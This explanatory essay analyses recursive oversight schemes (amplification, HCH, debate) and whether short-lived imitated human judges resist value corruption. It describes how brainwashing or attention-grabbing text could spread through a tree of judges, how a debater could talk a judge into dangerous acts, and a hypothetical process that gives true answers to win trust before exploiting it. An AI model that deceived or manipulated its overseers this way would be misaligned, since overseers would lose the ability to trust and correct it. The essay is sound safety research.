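# Safety arguments for recursive oversight with short-lived, human-imitating judges

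## Recursive oversight and imitated human judges

Recursive oversight is a family of proposals for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot check directly. These proposals split a hard question into many small ones and give each to a human, or to a model that imitates a human, who works on it briefly and returns an answer. *Amplification* combines these answers, level by level, into an answer to the original question. In *debate*, two AI systems argue over the original question and the human rules on one disputed step. Researchers at OpenAI published papers on both schemes in 2018. One worry about them is that the text they pass along might change what its readers want as well as what they believe.

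### Work that nobody can grade

A machine learning system learns from a training signal, such as a label or score, that indicates how well it did. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. Neither source works for setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, because one person cannot perform these tasks or take in enough of what the system observes to judge its performance. They call such tasks "beyond human scale".

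Waiting for results is often too slow to provide a training signal. A city may need about ten years to learn whether it chose the right transit system. Developers therefore tend to use a short-term proxy, such as how satisfied users say they are. This proxy rewards a system for influencing the people who grade it, and Christiano and his co-authors warn that a system which optimises it hard enough may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

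*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the same gap as a series of steps in difficulty. Sometimes a person can demonstrate the right behaviour. Sometimes the person can't perform it but can recognise it, such as a robot doing a backflip. Harder answers may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, though a second system could point it out. But that criticism may also be hard to assess, and may itself be flawed, so it needs to be checked by another critic. Recursive oversight aims to end this regress at a step a person can judge.

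### One question, taken apart

Christiano and his co-authors use the choice between two transit designs as their worked example. A trimmed version of their tree looks like this:

- Which of the two transit designs is better?
  - How useful would each one be?
    - Which routes or groups of riders does each serve badly?
    - How often would each be out of service?
  - What would each one cost in total?
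    - What did comparable projects cost to build?
    - How should costs today weigh against costs in thirty years?
  - What could go wrong with each?

Each point in the tree has a *judge*, written H, who is either a human or a model imitating one. The judge handles a single question in a bounded time, and then the system resets them. *Decomposition* is splitting a question into subquestions whose answers settle it. A *leaf* is a question that a judge answers without splitting it further, such as what comparable projects cost.

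Some of these questions are factual, and others involve value judgements. How much weight to give distant costs depends partly on interest rates and partly on how much the judge cares about the future. Weighing usefulness against cost and deciding which risks are acceptable are also value judgements. Christiano and colleagues intend the judge to make them. They have no outside measure of a good answer, so the goal is defined only by how the judge splits questions and combines the results. They hope the trained model will learn those value judgements along with the judge's skill. The judge's values therefore affect both the answers to the smallest subquestions and every step that combines answers.

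*Amplification* means producing a stronger answerer by letting a judge consult many copies of a weaker one. Call the current model X. The judge receives a question Q, asks X a useful subquestion Q₁, and receives an answer A₁, which may change what the judge asks as Q₂. After k rounds, the judge writes a final answer A. The combined system of the judge and the copies of X is written Amplify^H(X).

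*Distillation*, the other half of the method, trains one fast model to reproduce what the amplified group would answer. The developer collects pairs (Q, A) and trains X to go directly from the question to the answer. Then the cycle repeats with the improved X.

In the transit tree, X at first answers at random, so the judge can settle only the questions that need no help, such as the price of a comparable project. X learns to copy those answers. In the next pass, a judge asked for the total cost can give X the easy parts and combine its answers, and X learns to answer that question too. Eventually X can answer each main branch in a single step, which lets a judge take on the top question. Each pass splits a question only once, so it takes repeated passes to cover the depth of the tree.

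X can learn from a group of its copies even if ten of them together do only ten per cent better than one alone. If everything goes well, the final model approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of the judge would have said, but it need not reason the way the team did. Christiano and his co-authors expect it to find its own shortcuts and to solve some problems without breaking them into parts, so a safety property of the team does not automatically carry over to the model trained on it.

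"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" tested the training loop on five toy problems, including computing repeated applications of a shuffle of 64 items and finding the distance between two points in a network. A hand-written algorithm stood in for the human. X, the model being trained, learned all five with at worst a modest slowdown compared with a model trained on the correct answers. The results are decent evidence that the loop can be stable without an external objective, but they leave open whether people can split real questions in this way, as the paper acknowledges. The experiments also didn't test for corruption, because nothing in these problems could have manipulated the algorithm.

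### HCH, the idealised tree

Amplification approximates an ideal called *HCH*, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), which Paul Christiano first published in January 2016, describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on. Christiano offered HCH as the best precise definition he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", but granted that it had plenty of problems.

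A little notation makes one of the problems visible. Write H(Q; f) for the answer a judge gives to question Q when the machine beside them answers by the rule f. Then HCH is a rule f for which

f(Q) = H(Q; f) for every question Q.

Commenters on the post noticed that this is circular. If the judge passes every question along unchanged, the equation becomes f(Q) = f(Q), which any rule satisfies, and no Hugh in the chain does any work on the question. A judge who answers what they can and splits the rest into smaller questions avoids this, because the splitting eventually ends.

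The commenter cousin_it pointed to a worse solution. Suppose some text *b* brainwashes whoever reads it into giving *b* as their own answer. If every judge consults the machine at least once, then "answer *b* to everything" satisfies the equation. paulfchristiano agreed that when the chain of questions never ends, HCH has a whole class of solutions, and that excluding a bad one would take separate work. A tree of fixed depth is less vulnerable because its leaves answer without help, so *b* can appear only if a judge writes it first or the question contains it.

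Nobody can run HCH as defined because it requires unlimited copies of one person. The version somebody might build replaces the judge with a prediction algorithm P, which predicts what the human would say after consulting the same system. Christiano did not claim that this system would stay faithful to the human. He saw a tension between safety and capability, because a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect the human's interests. He left open whether a prudent person could have both.

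The basic definition describes *weak HCH*, in which only a question and its answer pass between judges. In the transit tree, the judge asked what could go wrong doesn't know the maintenance estimates unless the judge above includes them in the question. *Strong HCH* allows longer exchanges between a judge and the copies they consult, and it allows messages to contain *pointers* to other nodes in the tree. A judge who receives a pointer can question that node without first reading everything the node has seen. For example, the judge at the top could give the risk judge a pointer to the judge who worked on maintenance, and the risk judge could ask about ageing tunnels directly. Some writers use plain "HCH" for the strong version, which causes a fair amount of confusion. The choice between the two versions matters for corruption because pointers let a judge use a long or dangerous document while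 reading very little of it, but also connect judges whom weak HCH would have kept apart.

### Debate, and why the judge would be a model

The judge has an easier task in debate. In the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues describe, two AI systems see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements until a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge could not have surveyed every destination, but can rule on the passport. A debate follows one path through the tree of possible arguments, whereas amplification gathers answers from many branches. Debate's designers hope it will work because, they claim, "it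 is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They also have a theorem about how much such a game can settle when the judge is idealised. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda also from 2018, raises the questions of whether that claim holds outside "domains of easily fact-checkable statements" and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters surpass them at persuasion and deception.

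*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats debate as closely related to amplification and to *factored cognition*, a research programme at the organisation Ought in which a human breaks a task into subtasks of manageable length. All three rely on a great many small human judgements. One commenter on the HCH post proposed a tree with ten levels, in which each judge has a day to think and may ask ten questions. Answering a single question would take about 1.1 billion judges, or some three million years of human work. Christiano guessed that such a tree might get from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, though he added that most people were less optimistic.

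Distillation removes the need to run the whole tree, but a judge still has to help produce every training example. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model, H′, on records of the judge's decisions and let it do most of the judging. H′ only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which takes far less data than learning the task. In the toy problems, it needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposition algorithm per task, while learning directly from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Real tasks would need many more. H′ also needs constant retraining, because the answers it receives change as X improves. Irving and his co-authors use the same approach in debate, where a model predicts the human's verdict and developers can check the prediction by showing the same debate to a person.

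In a working system, most judges would be models imitating humans. A good imitation copies the human's weaknesses as well as their judgement, so a text that would persuade the human would probably persuade the model too.

### What counts as value corruption

*Value corruption* is a change in what a judge or reader wants or approves of, brought about in a way they would have objected to beforehand if they had fully understood it. The definition relies on their view from before the change because someone who has been thoroughly converted will usually be content with the conversion. A model judge that imitates a human is corrupted in this sense when its answers become those the human would give after such a change.

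Factual error does not meet the first condition, because it leaves the judge's aims unchanged. A judge who underestimates the maintenance bill may recommend the wrong design, but will correct the recommendation on seeing the right figure. A corrupted judge who sees that figure may look for another reason to keep the recommendation. Persuasion that the person would endorse does change their aims, but by a route they accept. Values also change slowly as people have children, move to another country or read widely, often without any particular influence that accounts for it. Slow change can still be corruption, as when a long series of answers is slanted slightly the same way and the reader would object to the slanting.

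The definition can't be tested directly, because nobody can give a judge a complete account of an influence and record the reaction, and the account might itself persuade the judge. The definition also gives strange results if people can object to the beliefs they ended up with. A devout person might object to any influence that would lead them to leave the faith, including a careful reading of its history. The objection therefore has to concern the means, such as threats, concealment or exploiting fatigue.

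The same true but one-sided statements can either mislead a judge or corrupt its values. For example, the judge on risks might list every real hazard of the first transit design and omit those of the second, leading the judge above to pick the second. That is a serious failure, but the judge above still has the goal of a safe and useful system and is only mistaken about which design provides it. It would be value corruption if the selection of facts changed the judge's concerns themselves, for instance if vivid accounts of delayed motorists and silence about bus passengers continued until the passengers no longer mattered much to the judge.

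Suppose a judge reads an argument that makes them want the project to fail, so they return a false cost estimate. If the argument worked by a trick that the judge would have rejected an hour earlier, this is plainly corruption. It is also an *attack*, an input that makes a judge stop behaving cooperatively, but an attack need not corrupt the judge. A judge who gives a false estimate under threat has been attacked, but their values haven't changed. A judge who learns that the planners mean to use the answer to clear a neighbourhood of its residents might also stop cooperating, for reasons they fully endorse and without having been corrupted.

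A sound moral argument is the hardest case for safeguard design. The judge who weighs present costs against future ones at first gives little weight to people who will ride the system in fifty years. The judge then reads in a subanswer that they would never discount people for living fifty miles away, so they need a reason to treat time differently. After thinking it over, the judge changes their mind. Their values may have changed more than in the sabotage case, but this is not corruption, because they would defend the way the change came about. A rule against any change in the judge's values would still forbid it. Irving and his co-authors would not want such a rule, because one thing they hope to learn is whether debate can move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. The safeguard has to distinguish good ways of changing the judge's values from bad ones, and the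 two can look much alike from outside.

### Where it can happen

The question from above or the answers from below can corrupt a judge inside the tree. Resetting the judge ends the change, but the judge's answer still goes up to someone else, and any subquestions the judge wrote have already gone down. If the system is learning as it goes, the answer may also become training data. A single bad question-answer pair among thousands would probably do little, but X could learn a pattern that recurs whenever a certain kind of text appears, and would then pass it on to every judge who consults it.

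The judge at the root faces the same sort of exposure, but nobody above them can notice a problem before their answer becomes the output. Debate has no tree of judges, so the judge who rules on the disputed step also gives the final verdict, after hearing from two systems trained to win verdicts. Irving and colleagues worry that a strong misaligned AI may be able to talk a human into dangerous acts through text alone.

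Unlike the judges, the person who reads the final output is a real human who is never reset and may read such outputs every day for years. They may also see text that no judge has read in full, because the debaters in Irving's scheme show the judge only small pieces of a long answer such as a hundred-page report. The designers reply that an honest debater could warn about a harmful report while most of it stays hidden, but this is true only if the rest of their safety claims hold. Keeping the judges safe also doesn't guarantee that the reader is safe. If asked for the speech most likely to turn a city against its bus passengers, a tree of uncorrupted judges might conscientiously help produce it, with each judge working on one paragraph.

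Developers can try to reduce all of these risks with careful people, honest models and output filters. The more ambitious claim for recursive oversight is that the arrangement of small questions and short-lived judges itself provides protection. To show that this structure rules out value corruption, someone would have to establish at least that: (1) no question or answer in the tree can corrupt the judge who sees it; (2) sound answers at lower levels lead to sound answers at higher levels, which is the step an inductive argument would need; (3) a trained imitation keeps these properties on inputs it has never seen; and (4) an output that left every judge unharmed will also leave its reader unharmed.

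## What a short life for each judge gains and loses

When the system resets a model judge, it erases the text the judge was reading but leaves the trained weights unchanged. The time limit on each judge makes training practical, because a developer can collect thousands of examples of what a person does in ten minutes but hardly any of what a person does in ten years. Supporters hope the limit also makes the system safer, because a judge with such a short life would never get far enough from where it started to become dangerous.

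### The argument from resetting

Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every copy of the judge starts in the same state, s₀, which the developer can study beforehand.
2. During one period of ordinary work, a judge's values move by at most some small distance D.
3. Each reset discards whatever change took place.
4. So no judge is ever further than D from s₀, however many questions the tree has already handled.

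Without resets, a judge who worked through n such periods could end up as far as nD away. Nobody knows how to measure D, but the comparison doesn't depend on its exact size.

A judge that runs for only an hour has little time to develop the loyalties and grudges that people pick up over years in a job. It also can't read as much, which leaves less room for an attack. The developer can test the same judge from the same starting state on thousands of sample questions and repeat any run that looks odd, which isn't possible with a person in their tenth year on a project.

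Premise 2 is the weak one because it covers only ordinary work. A text that could brainwash the judge might cause changes in a minute that normally take years, and the reset comes too late if the judge has already sent an answer.

Experiments on language models give the premise some support. In the tests of goal drift in *Technical Report* (2025), every agent strayed further from its original goal the longer it had spent on a temporary one, though some strayed much more than others. Newer models drift less. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues told models to maximise a simulated fund's profits while messages pressed them to favour low-emission companies. Over 30 steps, all except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal almost perfectly. If models can already hold a goal for that long unaided, a reset protects less against drift over short runs than it once did.

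Software developers use short-lived agents for a more mundane reason, which is to stop mistakes from piling up in what an agent reads. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a workflow in which a main agent divides programming work into bounded tasks and gives each to a fresh subagent that sees only its own task. Mistakes can still pile up in the main agent's context window, which has room for a million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). HCH is stricter because even the judge at the root has a short life.

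### Memory carried in messages

A tree of judges can drift even if no single judge can, because the judges send each other messages and the resets don't affect those. Suppose a judge who reads the message m writes the message g(m). Resetting the judge keeps g the same at every step, but after n steps the message is g applied n times to the original. The result can be far from the original even if g changes the message very little each time.

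Take a chain of 1,000 judges who each have an hour to work on the choice between two transit designs. Each one reads a 1,000-word summary of the work so far, adds what they have learned, and rewrites the summary at the same length for the next judge. At the start, 500 of the words concern bus passengers. Suppose each judge finds the other material slightly more interesting and trims the share for bus passengers by a fixed percentage:

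| Cut made by each judge | After 10 judges | After 100 judges | After 1,000 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 495 words | 452 words | 184 words |
| 1 per cent | 452 words | 183 words | none |

In the top row, the first judge removes half a word on average. A reviewer who compared each summary with the previous one would see nothing wrong anywhere in the chain. If each judge had added or removed half a word at random, the total would typically have changed by only about 16 words. But copies of one judge are likely to change the length in the same direction, so the shared starting state that keeps each judge close to s₀ also makes their small shifts add up.

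The resets still help here, because the last judge cares about bus passengers as much as the first did and would object if somebody pointed out what had happened. If the summary contains only evidence, that judge is misinformed but their values are intact. The case is worse if the summary also records what the city wants, because each judge would then treat a slightly altered statement of the aim as an instruction. The tree could end up serving an aim that its first judge would have rejected. A reader who relied on its reports for years might come to share that aim.

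Obvious precautions include attaching the original question to every message and having a reviewer compare the 500th summary with the first instead of the 499th. Consulting several judges at each level also shortens the path an answer takes. If each judge can consult ten others, three levels of splitting reach 1,000 leaves, and an answer from the bottom passes through only three more judges to reach the top. A long chain is the worst case for a question that divides neatly, but it may be unavoidable when each step needs the result of the last.

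Experiments with people and with models both show this kind of movement. In the web-based game of Telephone in *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (2021), participants passed phrases along separate chains, which moved towards the same linguistic expectations. By nearly all the measures used, the variation between chains fell to less than a quarter of its starting value. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) reports that biases too small to matter in one model's output can grow along a chain and draw the text towards a stable end state. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length, which is worrying if the aim is to preserve values. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) finds distortion in documents that models translate through several languages and back, and warns that the same may happen to any text that models regenerate repeatedly.

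The damage can be severe over long relays. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested models on repeated edits to a document, and even the strongest, GPT 5.4, scored below 60 per cent after 50 round trips. Irrelevant documents also did more harm as the relay went on. Removing them improved scores by 0.4 to 4 per cent after two interactions and by 2 to 8 per cent at the end of the run. This weakens the claim that short-lived judges are easy to test, because a test of one judge on one question would miss much of the harm that builds up over a relay.

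A second experiment by Menon and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on inherited aims. They took a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, gave its history to newer models, and let each one continue for ten steps. The instructions still stated the original goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had kept to the goal on their own, continued the drift. Models that reason before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini did so consistently. In a longer variant, where the goal changed partway through, several models invested new money correctly but left the old holdings in place. So attaching the original question to every message may not be enough to prevent drift, since a new judge can understand the goal and still build on what the previous one left behind.

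A model's own history can have the same effect. When the researchers kept one model throughout and reversed the goal in its instructions after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch to the new goal. That matters in a tree where every note comes from a copy of its reader. But these models read a full record of earlier actions, far more than one judge passes to another in weak HCH. Designers can also choose to pass on an amount between these two. In *OneDayAgent* (2026), an agent system for long everyday tasks, later subtasks inherit the task's accumulated state but not the detailed record of how earlier subtasks reached it.

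Strong HCH gives a judge access to more of the record, because a pointer lets the judge question a node that holds a long history. Several judges can also pass the pointer along without looking at what it leads to, so none of them has a chance to object. Training adds a longer memory, because the model X that answers the subquestions keeps what it learned from earlier rounds. A newly reset judge may therefore be consulting a system that has been changing for months.

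### What a judge cannot learn in an hour

Because each judge starts with no memory of earlier work, someone has to tell it everything that matters, and that person may not know what matters. If a judge has T minutes and spends r reading about the problem and w writing up the result, T − r − w minutes are left for progress. With ten minutes per judge, four for reading and two for writing, an hour of thinking takes 15 judges and two and a half hours of labour. If reading and writing take all ten minutes, the judges make no progress, however many there are.

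Ought ran into this problem in an experiment with programmers in late 2018. A player worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to someone who had not seen the puzzle. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve one. The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four in 48 hours of work. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and needing the whole ten minutes to read it. The same participant made progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

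The longest chain had 41 players, and a one-line bug remained in the code to the end because nobody had enough time to find it in a program of that size. One attraction of resetting is that each judge looks at the work afresh, but this helps only if the judge can see enough to notice the mistake. The experiment had no proper comparison with people working alone. Its players were inexperienced and spread thinly over many puzzles, so it doesn't show how well a practised team would do.

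Ought (2020) then tested trees of arguments, which are closer to HCH. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that they considered at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence for that step. The system accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

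The analysis covered 49 trees and 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument and the most favourable settings, the system accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. This result may overstate the system's reliability, because the researchers chose the settings after seeing the data, and with other reasonable settings only 60 per cent of the accepted claims were true. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. The results didn't establish that two levels worked better than one.

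Some of the mistakes came from lost context. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, based on quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults. This was clear from the whole review, but the evidence was scattered and would not fit into a 200-character quotation. Other reviews praised a film over a whole paragraph in which no single sentence was clearly favourable. In both cases, the tree would get the review wrong even if every judge were honest and careful.

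Practical skill is also hard to put into a message. An engineer with twenty years of tunnel work may see that an estimate is wrong before being able to explain why. Wei Dai has made a similar point about translators. An imitation of that engineer starts each hour with the twenty years of experience, because they are part of s₀, but it can't acquire the feel for this project that the engineer would have after six months.

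How much is lost depends on how easily the question can be split. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) gives a mathematical result for tasks that consist of known steps and have only one link between their first part and their second. Splitting such a task between two agents at that link never increases the total burden of carrying earlier material along, compared with having one agent do it all.

Splitting a task between agents reduces rereading, but the saving shrinks as the second agent needs more of the first agent's pages. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step produces one page, and every agent rereads all its own earlier pages at each step. One agent doing the whole task rereads 0 + 1 + … + 99 = 4,950 pages. Two agents doing 50 steps each reread 1,225 pages apiece, or 2,450 in total. If the second agent also needs one of the first agent's pages at every step, that adds 50 pages, for a total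 of 2,500. If it needs all 50 of them at every step, that adds 2,500 pages instead, and the total is again 4,950. The result also assumes that somebody knows the steps in advance. A judge who splits a new question has to guess which pages the others will need.

### Many short thinkers and one long one

Supporters often describe HCH as a substitute for one person thinking for a very long time. Before he introduced HCH, Christiano had defined a person's considered judgement in a similar way, as what the person would say after a few days with an oracle that could report their considered judgement on any other question. House-hunting shows why the comparison is appealing. Someone with years to spare could visit every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities, while someone with thousands of copies of themselves could send one to check a neighbourhood's schools and another to check its prices, and have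 others combine the findings and compare neighbourhoods in pairs.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that nobody in HCH thinks for a long time. He saw the tree as an infinite bureaucracy and could find no structural reason why it should match a person with years to think. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that the match need not be literal. He said the safety argument needs only that a large team of non-experts could be as capable as one expert, and that the long-thinking person is a way of making this plausible. This claim is more modest and easier to test, and it avoids the problem that a person who thought for ten thousand years might not keep their original values.

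Wentworth doubted the modest version as well. In a deliberately uncharitable 2022 post, he argued that ordinary working life already provides overwhelming evidence that people are bad at splitting up intellectual problems. For example, a business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows contract law, but he expected that an owner who also knew the law would write a better contract than the two of them together. That gap remains even though businesses have had strong financial reasons to close it for centuries. He accepted that production lines and competitive markets divide some work well, but he objected that a safety scheme has to divide nearly every problem it is used on, and one that can't be divided well can spoil the whole answer.

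An engineer who sided with him described teams of ten in which everyone had to understand much of everyone else's work. Sometimes the best way to fix a fault in a laser was to change an algorithm, which someone who knew only about lasers would not have suggested. The engineer thought replacing the ten with a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time would wreck the project.

Wei Dai replied that human organisations are a poor guide because their members want different things. Standard economic explanations of waste within and between firms rely on those differences, and copies of one person with the same goal would not have them. Wentworth answered that people who share a goal still have to find out what each other's time and work are worth. He had seen coordination fail in start-ups of about 20 people who were mostly trying to help. Shah added that once somebody has developed a way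 of working together for one model, every copy can use it, whereas a firm has to teach each employee separately. Wentworth agreed, but thought anyone relying on this advantage should make it central to their proposal and test it on people.

Wentworth and Shah also interpret the 2018 relay differently. Wentworth thought anyone with experience of companies should have expected it to fail. Shah had predicted much of the trouble before anybody played, but he had not concluded that the larger idea would fail. He thought he would have been significantly more optimistic if each player had 30 minutes. Since both sides expected the result, it can't do much to settle which of them is right.

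Wentworth argues that an enormous tree of judges can be corrupted even if every judge is short-lived and has good intentions. Somewhere in the tree, a judge may ignore the question and write that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is gripping, the next judge passes it on. Judges drop dull messages early and choose among the gripping ones higher up, so any message that reaches the root has been selected many times for holding attention. Shared goals don't prevent this, although judges who know about the danger could watch for it.

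A newer test shows that splitting a task can work for more than a million steps when the problem suits it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, just over a million. A single agent that gets 1 per cent of moves wrong would be expected to fail after about 100. They gave each move to a separate language model call, which received only the information it needed for that move, and used voting to catch mistakes. The system completed the puzzle without an error, and relatively small models were enough.

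This is strong evidence that short contexts need not limit the length of a task, but much weaker evidence on the transit question. The researchers divided the task into moves themselves and left open the problem of finding good divisions. Their method also needs the right answer at each step to be more likely than any particular wrong one. Any departure from the correct puzzle position is an error, but a summary of what a city's residents care about can't be checked that way, because its emphasis can shift.

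### Training judges in advance

Much of this dispute assumes a judge who arrives with no preparation. William Saunders, who worked on Ought's argument experiment, pointed out that HCH need not work that way. He compared three versions. In the first, a worker hired online answers each question using common sense. In the second, a safety team writes out 100 million possible questions, the subquestions for each, and simple code that combines the answers, so that a lookup table replaces the human. In the third, a worker named Bob has carefully studied the team's manual on how to split questions safely, and the team monitors his work. Bob is in effect a compressed form of a lookup table too large to write down.

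Saunders thought that relying on untrained workers was an incomplete reason to trust the system. Their good intentions and human concepts might not stop them from handing control, deliberately or by accident, to some unsafe process as the tree grew. He put more hope in the work of designing the manual, because the team could test it on people like Bob and learn how they use it. The team could also use the manual to teach judges to distrust an urgent message that doesn't answer the question, or to check a summary against its source.

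This recovers some of what a judge loses by having a short life. Practical lessons that a judge would otherwise learn on the job go into s₀, where the developers can inspect and test them before any question arrives. A commenter objected that the safety team would then have to foresee every important failure of reasoning, the burden human judges were meant to relieve. Saunders partly agreed, replying that Bob could still recover from a misspelled question that a lookup table couldn't handle, but that the team would need procedures to correct any error in the reasoning. If the manual contains a mistake, every copy of Bob starts with it, and each reset restores it.

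## The inductive argument and the property it must preserve

Nobody could read every answer in a tree with a billion judges, and reading a thousand would reveal little about the rest. A developer can instead argue by induction. If an unaided judge writes sound answers, and a judge who receives sound answers always writes another sound one, then every answer in the tree is sound, however large the tree grows. The developer therefore only has to study one judge working for an hour. The hard part is defining "sound", because the property has to carry over by itself from the answers a judge receives to the answer the judge writes, and also protect the person who reads the final result.

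### The argument in four conditions

Let A₀ be the judge working alone, and let each larger system be a judge who consults the system before it:

A₀(Q) = H(Q)

Aₙ₊₁(Q) = H(Q; Aₙ)

A₀, A₁ and so on are whole systems that answer questions, not single answers. The critique *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* writes the training method similarly, as A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])). The induction leaves out the Distil step, so it covers only the ideal tree, not the model trained on it.

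Let P be a property that an answer can have, and let S be a set of questions. Someone who wants to use the argument has to prove four things:

1. *Leaves:* when a judge working alone gets a question in S, their answer has P.
2. *Combining:* when a judge gets a question in S and every answer they receive has P, the answer they write also has P.
3. *Asking:* a judge who is working on a question in S, and has so far received only answers with P, asks the level below only questions in S.
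4. *Reading:* an answer with P does not corrupt the values of the person who reads it at the root.

The leaves condition covers A₀. Suppose that Aₙ gives answers with P to every question in S, and that Aₙ₊₁ is asked a question from S. The judge's first subquestion is in S, so Aₙ's answer to it has P. The second subquestion is therefore also in S and its answer has P, and so on until the judge has finished asking. Since the judge has received only answers with P, their own answer has P too. The argument therefore holds at every depth, and the reading condition protects the user.

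The asking condition is easy to overlook. Judges choose later questions based on earlier answers, so a single bad answer can lead the rest of the conversation out of S. The first question comes from someone outside the tree, who may want to break the system.

Some of the conditions on P are easy to meet. If P is "written in English", the first three hold trivially and the fourth fails. If P is "will not corrupt whoever reads it", the fourth is true by definition, but combining fails because ten harmless paragraphs can together form a speech that corrupts its readers. Choosing S involves a similar compromise. A small set of innocuous questions makes the judge's behaviour easier to predict, but makes it harder to do useful work without leaving the set. Christiano hoped to define S by measuring how complex a question is and keeping every judge's questions below a limit.

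The conditions also allow no exceptions. A judge who fails on one question in a million violates them, so a safety argument for a real tree would need an estimate of how often its judges fail as well as a proof.

### Why the tree needs a bottom

HCH in its original form is any rule f for which f(Q) = H(Q; f). It has no A₀, so the induction has no base case. The combining condition then shows only that if all of f's answers have P, then all of f's answers have P. This is true even when none of them have P, which is how cousin_it's brainwashing text can satisfy the equation.

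In the same comment on the post by paulfchristiano, cousin_it gave a subtler example. HCH might be irrationally convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. Each judge would believe this because the copy below reported it, and no judge would ever have seen a reason to believe it. A safeguard that looked for manipulative text might find nothing wrong with any message in the chain.

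The equation can also have no solution. One example is a judge who asks the machine a yes-or-no question and always gives the opposite of its answer. A finite tree of such judges gives a definite answer at each depth, but that answer flips with each added level, so it never converges.

Another commenter, Richard_Kennaway, suggested that judges should ask the machine only questions "smaller" than their own, in an ordering with no infinite descending chains. This removes the strange solutions. Suppose f and g both satisfy the equation and agree on every question smaller than Q. A judge working on Q then gets the same answers from either one and, if the judge's behaviour isn't random, writes the same answer. So f and g agree on Q, and by induction they agree everywhere.

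Real questions have no defined size, though. A judge may want to know A, which depends on B, which depends on C, which depends on A again. The commenter Vaniver proposed that judges pass down either a count of how many times the question has been split or the full list of questions above it, so that someone can notice the loop. The crudest version is a fixed depth, in which the count starts at n and falls by one at each level, and a judge who receives zero has to answer alone.

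That judge may get a question that is far too hard for them. Their answer still needs to have P, so P must allow for "I couldn't make progress on this", and the judge above must be able to respond sensibly to that answer.

### Four candidates for the property

Four properties come up repeatedly in the discussion of these schemes. None of them clearly meets all the conditions:

| Property | Leaves | Combining | Asking | Reading |
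|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Plausible for easy facts, if judges may abstain | Fails when a judge draws the wrong conclusion from true answers | Excludes many questions about values | Fails, because a true answer can still corrupt |
| Corrigible intent | Plausible for carefully chosen people | Fails without further guidance | Depends on how judges word their questions | Excludes deliberate corruption but not accidents |
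| Absence of attacks | Plausible if S is tame enough | Fails if a cooperative judge writes an attack by mistake | Fails if a harmless question leads to a dangerous one | Uncertain, because readers differ from judges |
| Being as well informed as any simpler computation | True only for very simple computations | Unproved | Conflicts with limits on what judges may see | Fails if the system knows of a danger and says nothing |

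Truth, which seems the natural choice for P, hardly applies to the value judgements in the tree, such as how much to care about people who will ride the trains in fifty years. True answers can also come from a process with bad motives. Christiano raised the case of one that gives true answers to earn trust and plans to exploit that trust later. Until it does, all its answers have P, and a judge who checks its record will find nothing wrong.

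The absence of attacks fits the worry about corruption more closely. But Wei Dai described how a text could do harm without attacking the judge who reads it. An AI outside the tree could search for a message that looks innocent and doesn't affect its first reader, but leads some later part of the tree to write a dangerous question. The philosopher he was answering had assumed that no AI-assisted adversary would have access to HCH, which may be reasonable for a private research tool but hardly for a public service.

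The reading condition is also doubtful, because text that is safe for a briefed and cautious judge might not be safe for a reader who is never reset.

### Knowing as much as any simpler computation

The last candidate concerns knowledge. If a plan produced somewhere in the system contains a trick, but the tree knows everything that went into it, the trick shouldn't work. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano calls the property he wants *ascription universality* and says his definition is preliminary.

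The definition first needs a way to say what a system believes. For a question-answering system A, we can ask questions in a fixed language L and treat the answers as A's beliefs. An arbitrary computation C might not answer questions, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of inferring beliefs from its behaviour. For example, an observer could assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves that it expects black to win a certain line. The observer could instead assume that it is trying to look human and infer what it believes about human players. A has to compete with every set of beliefs inferred in this way. Christiano does not define "reasonable" formally, but the method of inference must not do the difficult reasoning itself.

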